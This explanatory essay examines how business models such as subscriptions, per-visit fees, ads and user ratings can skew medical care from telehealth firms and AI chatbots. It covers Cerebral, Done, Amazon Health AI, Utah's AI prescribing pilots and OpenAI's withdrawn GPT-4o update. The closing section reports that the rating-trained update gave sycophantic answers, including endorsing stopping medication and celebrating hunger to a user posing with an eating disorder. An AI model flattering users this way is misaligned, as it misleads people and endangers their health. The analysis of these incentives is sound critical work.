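Cerebral and Done sold online mental health care in the United States for a monthly fee. Their clinicians could prescribe stimulants such as Adderall for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). These drugs help many people with ADHD, but they are addictive and tightly controlled under US law. Executives at both companies came to see prescriptions as a way to keep subscribers paying. Neither company used a chatbot to prescribe, and the criminal cases did not concern money from drugmakers. The cases show fairly clearly how a patient's own monthly fee can affect medical decisions.

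The evidence on Cerebral comes mostly from its own admissions. In November 2024, it accepted a detailed statement of facts as true in a non-prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2024). At Done, a jury convicted the founder and the clinical president, and the details come from government summaries of the trial. Prosecutors also charged Done itself, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme*, but an indictment is only an allegation.

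### Cerebral's prescription targets

Cerebral's subscribers could choose therapy, medication management or both. A first visit lasted 30 minutes, and follow-ups lasted 15. Most clinicians were contractors who earned $35 to $45 a visit.

In 2021 Cerebral began tracking how many patients on medication plans got a prescription after their first visit. The share had fallen from about 95% in January to 91% in March. The chief executive believed patients with prescriptions stayed longer, so he called this measure the company's "HIGHEST PRIORITY" and set a target of 95%. No medical research supported that target, and the measure counted every patient on a medication plan, whether or not their condition called for a drug.

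Another executive pointed out that there were good reasons not to prescribe at a first visit, since the patient might want time to think or might be seeking drugs to misuse. Cerebral still told supervisors to speak to clinicians who left more than 20% of new patients without a prescription, and to discipline them where appropriate. It also offered supervisors bonuses for raising the prescription rate.

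The rate fell anyway, to about 83% in December 2021, and did not recover. Clinicians may have resisted the pressure, or Cerebral may have been attracting more patients who did not need a drug.

A second campaign concerned stimulants. In October 2021 Cerebral's leaders found that retention was about 5% to 8% higher among ADHD patients who took a controlled drug than among those who took another ADHD drug. That gap may sound small, but it compounds. If a share r of subscribers stays each month, the average subscriber pays

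total fees = monthly fee / (1 − r).

If a subscription has a hypothetical monthly fee of $100 and 80% of subscribers stay each month, the average subscriber pays $500 in total. If monthly retention is 5% higher, at 84%, the total is $625. The extra $125 corresponds to the fee in the simple model from the first section.

The comparison does not prove that stimulants made people stay, because patients who were surer of their diagnosis may have been more likely both to get a stimulant and to keep their subscription. Cerebral still acted on the figure. In November 2021, 52.7% of its 2,128 patients with ADHD and no other condition had a stimulant prescription. The company planned to raise that share to 70% within two months, and eventually to "near 100%".

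Between December 2021 and February 2022, Cerebral emailed more than 500 clinicians and flagged over 1,700 patients' charts. The emails asked clinicians to consider switching the patient to a first-choice drug or correcting the recorded diagnosis. Leaders concluded that 240 of the 800 patients flagged in one month had received prescriptions they would not otherwise have had. That count is probably too high, because it seems to include every chart a clinician dealt with, and some clinicians may have changed only the diagnosis. Even if the true number were half that, a campaign to retain subscribers would have changed the treatment of more than 100 people in a month.

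Cerebral had a medical argument for the campaign. Stimulants are generally the first treatment choice for adults with ADHD and no other condition, and the chief executive wrote that the company "should not be shying away" from them. On this view, a clinic that prescribed stimulants to barely half of these patients was treating too few.

The argument holds only if the patients had ADHD. Some clinicians had told Cerebral that many patients' ADHD was "questionable" and that clinicians had to rely on what patients told them. Cerebral also paid clinicians an extra $10 for a required database check when they prescribed a stimulant for ADHD, but nothing for such checks with any other diagnosis. Its leaders recognised that this could encourage clinicians to diagnose ADHD. A reviewer who only compared each prescription with the recorded diagnosis would have missed a wrong diagnosis, because the drug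 would still have matched it. Checking a chatbot's recommended treatments against the conditions it suggested would likewise fail to show whether it suggested those conditions too readily.

### Done's automatic refills

Done's leaders went much further. The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026) calls Done's business model "subscription for prescription". Patients paid monthly, and prescribers signed refills in response to a computer-generated message that the patient wanted one.

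According to the evidence at trial, Done capped first visits at half the length of a typical examination and pressured clinicians to diagnose ADHD. It paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed an Adderall prescription every 30 seconds. Its clinical president, David Brody, prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 people he had never evaluated. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Refills continued while patients were in psychiatric hospitals against their will, and in some cases after they had died.

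DEA's *Digital Health Company Cofounder/CEO and Clinical President Convicted in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2025) reports that Done aimed for higher approval ratings than the best-rated American retailers, and offered a second opinion to patients who complained that a clinician had denied them Adderall. Cerebral had a milder policy until 2022, which let patients who did not get a controlled drug ask for a different clinician. Staff warned that patients were shopping for a lenient one. A chatbot user can do the same by rewording a question until the answer changes.

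In November 2025, the jury convicted Brody and the founder, Ruthia He, of illegally distributing Adderall and conspiring to commit health care fraud. In July 2026, a judge sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million. The government estimated that the scheme involved over 37 million pills and $90 million, slightly less than its estimate after the verdict.

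Done's leaders ignored repeated legal warnings, so their conduct is a poor guide to what an ordinary subscription company would do. Cerebral is a better guide because it used targets, monthly reports and bonuses, which are common management tools. A company could apply the same tools to a chatbot by tracking how many subscribers renew after each kind of answer.

### Other ways to keep subscribers

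A company can also retain subscribers by making it hard to leave. New York's attorney general found that Cerebral made people cancel by email and then complete further steps, such as a survey. When the delay ran past a billing date, Cerebral charged for another month, according to Newsday. Cerebral agreed in December 2023 to pay $740,000, most of it to 16,552 subscribers, but said it "has not admitted any wrongdoing" (Commins, 2023). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, also charged Cerebral with breaking its promises of easy cancellation and sharing patients' health data for advertising. Cerebral agreed in 2024 to pay over $7 million to settle those charges.

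Fierce Healthcare's *DOJ seeks immediate asset freeze, receivership against telehealth company Zealthy* reports similar accusations against Kyle Robertson, Cerebral's former chief executive, over hard-to-cancel subscriptions at Cerebral and his next company, Zealthy. These are allegations, and Cerebral's admissions are not admissions by Robertson.

The criminal settlement cost Cerebral less than the FTC's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million* reports that the company gave up $3,652,000, the revenue that prosecutors attributed to the growth in ADHD patients on stimulants. Prosecutors deferred a further fine of $2,922,000 because Cerebral could not afford it, and they expect to waive it if the company's finances do not improve. Practice Fusion had to pay many times what it had received from Purdue, but under this settlement Cerebral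 has so far had to return only its estimated gain. That would do little to deter a company that expects not to be caught. Cerebral also faced other consequences: it dismissed its chief executive in May 2022 and stopped prescribing controlled drugs that October.

### Payment per consultation in Sweden

In Sweden, by contrast, online doctor services earned a payment for each consultation. *Short- and intermediate-term impact of DTC telemedicine consultations on subsequent healthcare consumption* (Dahlgren, Spånberg and colleagues, 2023) examined what patients in the Stockholm region did after seeing a doctor online in the first half of 2018. The study matched 50,430 users of online doctors with 98,914 people who had seen a doctor only in person, had the same diagnosis and were alike in sex, age group, education and number of chronic illnesses. It compared how each group's consultations changed,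 using monthly counts from two years before the visit to six months after it.

In the model, online patients had 1.097 further consultations over six months. They would have had 0.962 if they had followed the same pattern as the other patients. The increase of 0.135, or 14%, is about one extra consultation for every seven patients. Most of it came in the first month, when online patients had 0.062 extra consultations online and 0.025 in person.

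The way providers were paid could explain some of this. Health centres in Stockholm got most of their money as a fixed sum per registered patient, so another visit brought them little, while an online company earned more each time a patient came back. This explanation best fits the extra online consultations in the first month, which make up less than half of the total increase. The online companies had no such financial reason to send patients to a doctor in person.

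Even the online share has other possible causes. An online doctor cannot press on a sore abdomen, so some patients need a second contact. Others may have found an app easier than waiting for an appointment, although it cost slightly more. The choice of comparison group also exaggerates the online difference. Dahlgren and colleagues limited that group to people who had no online consultations during the whole study, which excluded anyone who saw a doctor in person and then followed up online.

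The pattern across illnesses also suggests that payment was not the only cause. The companies were paid for each consultation whatever the diagnosis, yet there was no clear increase after consultations for urinary and genital conditions. Many of these are simple infections that a doctor can treat without an examination.

The study cannot isolate the effect of payment because it did not include online doctors on both kinds of contract. It also does not show that the extra visits were wasteful, since health centres with a fixed income and long waiting lists may have been providing too few. Dahlgren and colleagues note that an earlier study with a similar design found that users of an online service more closely tied to regular care cost less than their matched controls.

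### What the subscriber is paying for

A company that charges per consultation earns more when patients come back. Under a fixed monthly fee, each visit adds expense but no revenue, which helps explain why Done shortened first appointments and refused to pay for follow-up. A subscription company's other incentives depend on why people subscribe.

| What the customer pays for | What keeps the money coming | Likely error |
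|---|---|---|
| Each consultation | Another consultation | Unnecessary follow-up |
| A subscription to obtain a treatment | Continued treatment | Unneeded prescriptions and too few checks |
| A subscription for general access | A service that still seems worth the fee | Answers that please, whatever the treatment |

Suppose a clinic charges $100 a month for ADHD care and loses 10% of its patients each month. By the earlier formula, a patient who stays is worth $1,000 in future fees. If refusing a stimulant raises the chance that the patient leaves by 50 percentage points, the refusal costs the clinic $500 on average. If a general chatbot charges $20 a month and loses 5% of its subscribers each month, a subscriber is worth $400. A user told they probably don't have ADHD may be annoyed, but they also use the chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets. If the answer raises the chance of cancelling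 by one percentage point, it costs the company $4 on average. These numbers are invented, but a similar gap is likely whenever one refusal removes the only reason for subscribing.

A general subscription therefore gives a company little reason to favour any particular drug. It does give a weak reason to go along with what each user already wants, which for some is Adderall. The bias is stronger if the company trains its model on users' approval.

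Some AI services are closer to Cerebral's model. Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, plans a pilot in Utah in which AI will renew prescriptions for drugs such as common antidepressants (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). In April, PYMNTS reported a price of $19 a month in *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Like Done's subscribers, Legion's would be paying to continue a treatment.

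Utah's rules exclude much of what went wrong at Done. The AI may not renew controlled drugs, start a new drug or change a dose, and a clinician must check each of the first 250 requests before the renewal goes through. After that, unclear or risky requests still go to a clinician. A conflict of interest remains with patients who might benefit from stopping or changing their medicine, since they would no longer need the renewals. Utah could look for skew by checking whether the AI refers patients to a clinician less often once the early reviews end.

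### Paid chatbots

Claude's paid plans cover far more than health, so they belong with general subscriptions. Anthropic has no advertisers to satisfy. It could keep its subscribers by giving accurate answers, or by encouraging them to return to the chatbot with every twinge when one good explanation would have been enough.

A flat fee also limits how much use the company wants. Each reply costs money to generate, so the most profitable subscriber uses the service just enough to keep paying for it. That weakens the incentive to prolong conversations, but it gives the company a reason to spend less on each answer, for example by sending a medical question to a cheaper model, which a user would struggle to notice.

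A company that sells several plans has a further reason to limit the cheaper ones. If the free version explained a blood test as well as the paid version, fewer people would upgrade. Charging for convenient extras, such as a chart of past results, does little harm. It would be much worse if the free version missed a dangerous drug interaction that the paid version flagged.

People who cannot afford a subscription get the free version, which often carries advertising. A company can use that advertising to improve the free version, but the advertising can also change what subscribers get. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) mathematically models a chatbot company that combines advertising and subscriptions. In the model, the company has no competitors and sets the quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. Users differ in how much they value quality, and each picks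 the plan that suits them best. It assumes that better answers cost more to produce, and that advertising makes answers less useful while better answers make the advertising more valuable.

If the company in the model sells only subscriptions, it gives some people no useful service, because customers on expensive plans would switch to a good cheap one. Advertising can make it profitable to serve those people, so some users of the fully ad-funded version gain. Users of the middle plans, which carry some advertising, get lower quality than they would with subscriptions alone. People who pay to avoid advertising are also worse off, because the company can charge them more for the same service.

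The price of the ad-free plan rises because the alternatives get worse. Suppose a user values the ad-free plan at $40 a month and a middle plan at $25. The middle plan costs $10, so it gives the user a gain of $15, and the company can charge at most $25 for the ad-free plan before the user switches. If advertising and lower quality reduce the middle plan's value to $20 and its price stays the same, the company can charge $30 for the same ad-free plan.

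Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for users overall than either no limit or a ban. The limit makes the cheaper plans more useful while preserving some of the revenue that pays for them. This supports OpenAI's argument that advertising can widen access, but not the idea that more advertising always widens it further.

These results apply only partly to health. ChatGPT has competitors, which should restrain the price of its ad-free plans. In the model, users also know how good each plan is. Real patients often cannot tell, so a company might provide lower quality than the model predicts. The model also measures quality on a single scale, which cannot represent an answer that is excellent except for favouring one drug.

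The model also measures users' gains by how much they value better answers, which in practice means how much they will pay. A healthy subscriber might pay $20 a month for better recipes, while someone with diabetes and no insurance may be unable to pay anything for advice about insulin. A limit on advertising that was best for users in total could still leave the person with diabetes with too weak a chatbot. A company could reduce that risk by using its best medical AI model on every plan and charging for other features.

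## Assistants that lead to their owner's services: Amazon Health AI

Amazon owns a health chatbot, a chain of clinics and an online pharmacy. When the chatbot, Health AI, suggests seeing a clinician, it can connect the user with one at Amazon's One Medical clinics. Amazon's pharmacy can then sell the user whatever that clinician prescribes.

Nobody has shown that Health AI's advice is skewed. The best evidence on how such tools judge urgency comes from studies of older symptom checkers and a trial of general chatbots with no affiliated clinic.

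### From a question to a clinic and a pharmacy

Health AI started in January 2026 as a feature for One Medical members. In March, Amazon began adding it to its website and shopping app, aiming to reach all its US customers. Users need an Amazon health profile, but they don't have to subscribe to Prime or join One Medical. Amazon announced no charge for the chat itself.

The assistant can answer general questions without seeing any records. If the user gives One Medical permission, the assistant also reads their medical history, medications, laboratory results and clinical notes through the networks US healthcare providers use to share records. It can also look at relevant Amazon purchases, such as vitamins or a blood-pressure monitor. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*, Amazon promises not to use protected health information from One Medical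 or Amazon Pharmacy for its ads or to market general merchandise.

Users who need care can message a One Medical clinician, talk to one by video or book an in-person visit. Health AI can also send the clinician a request to renew a prescription, and it recommends products from Amazon's store when users ask for them. Amazon's direct earnings from a message visit depend on who the user is.

| User | Price of a message visit | Amazon's direct gain from one more visit |
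|---|---|---|
| Prime member using the introductory offer | Free, for up to five visits | None, and Amazon bears the cost of the clinician's time |
| One Medical member | Covered by membership, at $99 a year with Prime or $199 without | None, and Amazon bears the cost of the clinician's time |
| Anyone else | $29 | $29, minus the cost of the clinician's time |

For many Prime members, then, Amazon would save money in the short run if Health AI answered their questions without sending them to a clinician. The free visits may still pay off if those members later buy more visits or fill a prescription at Amazon Pharmacy. The offer covers more than 30 conditions, including pink eye, urinary infections and hair loss. Hair-loss drugs work only while the patient keeps taking them, so one free visit could lead to years of orders.

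The pharmacy matters most when the drug is expensive. In September, One Medical expanded its weight-loss care to 48 states, charging $39 for a chat and $59 for a video visit, with same-day drug delivery from Amazon Pharmacy (Pennic, 2026, *Amazon One Medical Expands On-Demand GLP-1 Care to 48 States*). A pharmacy keeps only part of the price of a drug such as Zepbound, but the patient may pay that price every month.

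### Amazon's case, and the place of outside doctors

Amazon argues that patients put off care because it is expensive and confusing, and are tired of repeating their medical history to every new clinician. Waiting times support the argument. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) cites a survey that found an average wait of 23.5 days for a non-urgent physical with a family doctor in large US cities. Someone with a urinary infection could describe the symptoms to Health AI, message a clinician and order an antibiotic in the same app, whereas a chatbot that only gives advice would leave that person to find a doctor.

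Health AI also offers care from outside Amazon, though it is unclear whether it does so on equal terms. Users could choose any pharmacy from the start, which weakens the conflict of interest over drugs. For appointments, Amazon's March announcement describes a direct connection only to One Medical. One Medical's clinicians can refer patients to specialists at partners such as Cleveland Clinic and Rush, a Chicago hospital group. Athni calls the arrangement a "pipeline from digital triage to in-person clinic visit".

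That changed in September, when the appointment-booking company Zocdoc began letting users book other doctors inside Health AI. Pennic (2026) reports in *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable* that doctors pay Zocdoc a one-time fee for each new patient it finds them. It is unclear whether Amazon gets a share, or whether Health AI shows One Medical first. The order matters because a user who feels ill may take the first appointment on the screen.

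### Triage as a threshold

A triage system needs a threshold for how likely a serious condition must be before it advises a visit. A lower threshold misses fewer serious conditions, including emergencies, but sends more people to care they don't need.

Suppose a visit costs a user $50 in fees, time and worry, and finding a serious condition early is worth $1,000 to them. If the chance of a serious condition is p, the visit is worth making when

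1,000p > 50,

which means when p is above 5%.

Now suppose the company that owns the assistant also owns the clinic and makes $10 profit on each visit. As in the simple model in the first section, it bears fifty cents for every dollar of harm to users. Below the 5% threshold, a visit harms the user by 50 − 1,000p on average, so the company gains from advising one when

10 > 0.5 × (50 − 1,000p),

or when p is above 3%. The profit has lowered the threshold by two percentage points.

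Suppose 1,000 people use the assistant. The chance of a serious condition is 30% for 100 of them, 7% for 200, 4% for another 100, and about 0.3% for the other 600. About 50 of the 1,000 therefore have a serious condition.

| Threshold | Visits advised | Serious conditions found | Serious conditions missed | Unnecessary visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 44 | 6 | 256 |
| 3% | 400 | 48 | 2 | 352 |

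If every user follows the advice and pays $29, the company's revenue rises by a third, from $8,700 to $11,600. The extra 100 visits cost users $5,000 but bring them benefits worth only $4,000. The company could still truthfully announce that its assistant now misses two serious conditions per 1,000 users instead of six, and anyone who counted only missed conditions would conclude that the assistant had improved.

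Amazon has Health AI send customers to a human clinician when it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. This is a sensible precaution, but Amazon decides how much uncertainty triggers a referral, and the clinician will often work for One Medical. Amazon also requires the assistant to match or exceed clinicians on safety-critical decisions before release. If that test mostly measures missed dangers, an assistant that refers customers at a lower level of uncertainty would be more likely to pass.

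One Medical provides primary care, so Amazon gains financially when a user books a clinic visit, but not when the user stays at home or goes to hospital. This could in theory bias advice towards the clinic, both for users with a cold who would otherwise stay at home and for users with chest pain who would otherwise call an ambulance. But Amazon has strong reasons to send users with chest pain to hospital, because a missed heart attack could bring a lawsuit and bad publicity.

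### Innocent reasons for sending people to a doctor

Fear of that lawsuit can produce the same advice as a wish to sell visits. Suppose another company owns no clinic and earns nothing when its users see a doctor. It also bears fifty cents for every dollar of harm, but expects to pay an extra $333 in legal costs for each serious condition it misses. It advises a visit when

333p > 0.5 × (50 − 1,000p),

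which again means when p is above 3%. Both companies would send the same 400 people to a doctor, so over-triage alone does not prove commercial skew.

Developers have other innocent reasons for caution. A program cannot feel an abdomen or see how ill someone looks. Developers are also more likely to hear about a missed stroke than an unnecessary visit, because the stroke patient's family will complain, while the person who went unnecessarily may simply feel reassured.

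Symptom checkers, the programs that asked users set questions before chatbots became popular, already tended to be cautious. In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (2015), Semigran, Linder and colleagues tested 23 of them on 45 written cases. The tools that offered triage advice got the urgency right in 80% of emergencies, but in only 33% of cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home. These results are a poor guide to how a current chatbot performs because the software is now more than a decade old.

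*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies and found triage accuracy ranging from about 49% to 90%. An earlier review, *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services for urgent health problems* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019), concluded that automated triage tended to be more cautious than health professionals.

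Symptom checkers may have become less cautious over time. In the 2015 test, they overstated urgency almost three times as often as they understated it. When Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues repeated the test for *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022), the two errors were about equally common. Overall accuracy had barely changed, so the tools were mostly understating urgency in place of overstating it.

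No known study has tested whether health assistants send more people to care when their owners sell appointments. Comparing existing products would not settle the question, because they also differ in their medical rules, their users and the laws they operate under. A better test would use one assistant and vary only whether a visit earns its owner money. Amazon's prices nearly allow this, since the same visit is free for some users and costs others $29. A researcher could describe identical symptoms from both kinds of account and compare how often Health AI suggests a clinician.

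### When people do not follow the advice

The example of 1,000 users assumed that everyone followed the assistant's advice. A 2026 University of Oxford trial suggests that many would not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek care. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or, in a control group, any source they liked.

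When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time and chose the right level of care about 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. Some left out important details, and others did not act on good suggestions from the models. Participants tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was.

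The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, which may have made them less careful than real patients. Because the chatbots had no clinic to promote, the trial provides no evidence about commercial skew.

It does show why a booking button matters. If people often misread or ignore a chatbot's advice, a small skew in the text may have little effect on where they go for care. Offering an appointment in the next message makes the advice much easier to follow. Some people with a serious illness would get care they might otherwise have missed, and lowering the threshold for recommending care would more reliably lead to paid visits.

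### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has let some companies' AI systems authorise prescriptions. Under temporary agreements, the state does not enforce certain licensing rules, and the companies accept limits on what their systems may do.

The first company, Doctronic, already had a smaller business like Amazon's. It offers a free chatbot and sells $39 video visits with doctors in its network. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, allows Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the original list at 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression.

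Nolla Health's pilot followed in October 2026. Its AI can assess a patient's acne and issue a first prescription, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that some patients are already using it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company 12 months for the pilot, starting the day it makes the service available. The table also draws on the Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

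| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient pays | $4 per renewal | From $4.99 a month |
| What the AI may do | Renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days | Diagnose low-severity acne in adults and prescribe a listed cream or gel |
| What it may not do | Start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug | Prescribe pills, or treat severe acne or patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding |
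| What the payment would favour | More renewals | A prescription over none, and continued treatment |

Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic charges a fee, which the company says covers identity checks and the cost of retrieving medical records. This appears to conflict with the agreement, in which Doctronic promised that users would pay nothing for verification.

A fee per renewal also brings in more money when renewals are shorter. A patient who renews every 30 days pays about $48 a year, while one who renews every 90 days pays about $16 for the same drug. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, in person or online. This protects patients, but it could also bring Doctronic revenue, since the company sells online visits.

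### What a short list prevents

Doctronic's AI can only renew what someone else prescribed, so it cannot favour one brand over another. The patient chooses which pharmacy receives the prescription. The main remaining risk is that the AI will renew a drug the patient no longer needs. Omeprazole, a stomach-acid drug on the list, is a plausible example, since some people keep taking it long after the problem has gone.

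Nolla's AI chooses a drug, but only from standard acne treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The rules prohibit isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Nolla could still gain by treating spots that would have cleared up without a prescription, or by scoring severe acne as mild enough to treat, since a patient it turns away has little reason to subscribe. But each such patient would bring in only $4.99 a month, which is little compared with what Nolla would lose if the state withdrew its permission.

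The companies also face legal consequences. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, patients can still sue, and the companies must carry malpractice insurance or set aside their own money to pay claims. In the simple model, this raises w, the cost to the company of each dollar of harm.

### What changes as review loosens

At first, a doctor checks each of Doctronic's renewals before it reaches the pharmacy. The original agreement required this for the first 250 patients. The state now requires it for 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and must give its approval before that group moves to the next stage. Under the agreement, doctors then review renewals for 1,000 patients after they are issued. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

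Review of Nolla's prescriptions loosens similarly. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah office describes a stricter process for this type of pilot. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription, and a company can apply to move on only after the doctors have agreed with its AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, with no missed safety exclusions.

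The AI's advice could be skewed even with a 95% agreement rate, which allows 50 disagreements in 1,000 cases. If the AI prescribed too readily in 25 of those and too reluctantly in the other 25, its errors would look like ordinary mistakes. If it prescribed too readily in all 50, the agreement rate would be the same, but every error would have favoured the company.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months, in which the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and a second doctor accepted most of the rest. Doctors called 31% of the AI's refusals "overly cautious". Out of every 100 requests, doctors thought about nine refusals were unnecessary, and the first doctor questioned six or seven approvals. The doctors worked with Doctronic, and the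 state has begun an independent review.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The doctors' reviews support doing so, and patients would get their medicine with less trouble. Approving more renewals would also bring in more fees and save doctors' time. Doctronic therefore benefits from less caution, whereas a company that sells visits would benefit from more caution.

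The Utah office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to a human. But according to Medical Economics, patients whose renewals Doctronic's AI does not approve can get a free video visit, and someone has to pay the doctor. Suppose the visit costs Doctronic $20 and a doctor's check of an approved renewal costs $5. If doctors check every approval, each one saves the company $15 compared with a referral. If they check one in ten, the average cost of checking falls to 50 cents and the saving rises to $19.50. The incentive grows only a little, but most approved renewals then reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them, though pharmacists can still question them.

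Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state in April with concerns about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board wanted the pilot suspended immediately, but the state let it continue and set up a joint working group with the board.

Checking only a small sample also makes a gradual change slow to detect. Suppose Doctronic's AI approved 1,000 renewals a month, doctors checked 5% of them, and the share that were unjustified doubled from 2% to 4%. The doctors would find about two unjustified renewals a month instead of one, which could easily be chance. Over a year they would find about 24 instead of 12, a difference large enough to investigate, but by then the AI would have approved about 480 unjustified renewals.

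## Optimising for approval and use: the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that agreed with users too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company had begun rewarding the model for answers that users rated highly. No clinic, drugmaker or advertiser was involved, but user approval is one of the engagement metrics that tend to rise with revenue. OpenAI has described in unusual detail what happened when it gave approval more weight.

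### What OpenAI changed

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

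The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say how much the ratings alone contributed.

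It is also unclear whether the use of ratings was new. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of shaping the model, and blames the update's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the second account to mean that OpenAI had used the ratings as an additional reward for the first time. He thought that using them at all was risky.

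OpenAI admits that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg. The model also endorsed stopping medication, according to the software blog post *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (tianpan.co, 2026). These examples don't show how often the model gave such responses, and OpenAI's accounts give no rate.

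Before the release, a few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and its other tests looked good. In an A/B test, where a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, the first group seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of these positive results. Users' approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

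### How ratings can reward agreement

The reward that an answer earns in training combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. With only two signals, the calculation might be

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight that the developer gives to approval.

Suppose a user writes that they feel much better and have decided to stop their antidepressant today. One answer explains that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and suggests calling the prescriber first. It scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for approval. A second answer congratulates the user on taking control, and scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If w, the weight on approval, is 0.2, the first answer scores higher overall, by 0.78 to 0.58. If w is 0.5, the second scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. The order changes when w is 0.4.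 The developer might notice nothing unusual while raising w from 0.3 to 0.5, because quality and approval don't conflict for most questions.

The approval score has this bias because people rate an answer when they read it, before they know how the advice turned out. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, but it can also mean that the user did not want to hear a correct answer, and the button records both in the same way.

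The GPT-4o update shows that the first of the five routes, through training, can change what a real product tells people about their health, even if nobody intends to profit. It is not a proven case of commercial skew, because OpenAI did not suggest in either of its accounts that it added the ratings to raise revenue.

User ratings are also only one cause of sycophancy, so a company could remove the thumbs-up button and still have a model that agrees too easily. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites earlier research that found sycophancy in five commercial assistants and attributed it to training on human preferences in general. *When helpfulness backfires* examines how too much emphasis on being helpful can lead models to give false medical information.

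### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Doctors who treat patients online also receive ratings. WHYY's *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles* describes a 2018 study by Kathryn Martinez of the Cleveland Clinic and colleagues. The study covered 8,437 online visits with 85 doctors between 2013 and 2016 for colds and other respiratory infections. Two-thirds of the patients received an antibiotic, although most of these infections are viral and antibiotics do not work against viruses. A pediatrician outside the study estimated that the doctors prescribed antibiotics about twice as often as they should have.

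A prescription for an antibiotic was more strongly associated with patients' satisfaction than any other factor in the study. The table compares the study's results with those of a later paper, *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024). The exact shares for the earlier study come from HealthExec.

| | American Well, 2013–2016 | Included Health, 2021–2022 |
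|---|---|---|
| Visits with an antibiotic prescription | 66% | 14.8% |
| Five stars after no prescription | 72.5% | 92.4% |
| Five stars after a prescription for another drug | 86% | 95.6% |
| Five stars after an antibiotic prescription | 90.9% | 97.7% |

In the earlier study, prescriptions for other drugs were associated with about three-quarters as much improvement in ratings as antibiotic prescriptions. Many patients may simply have wanted a prescription of some kind.

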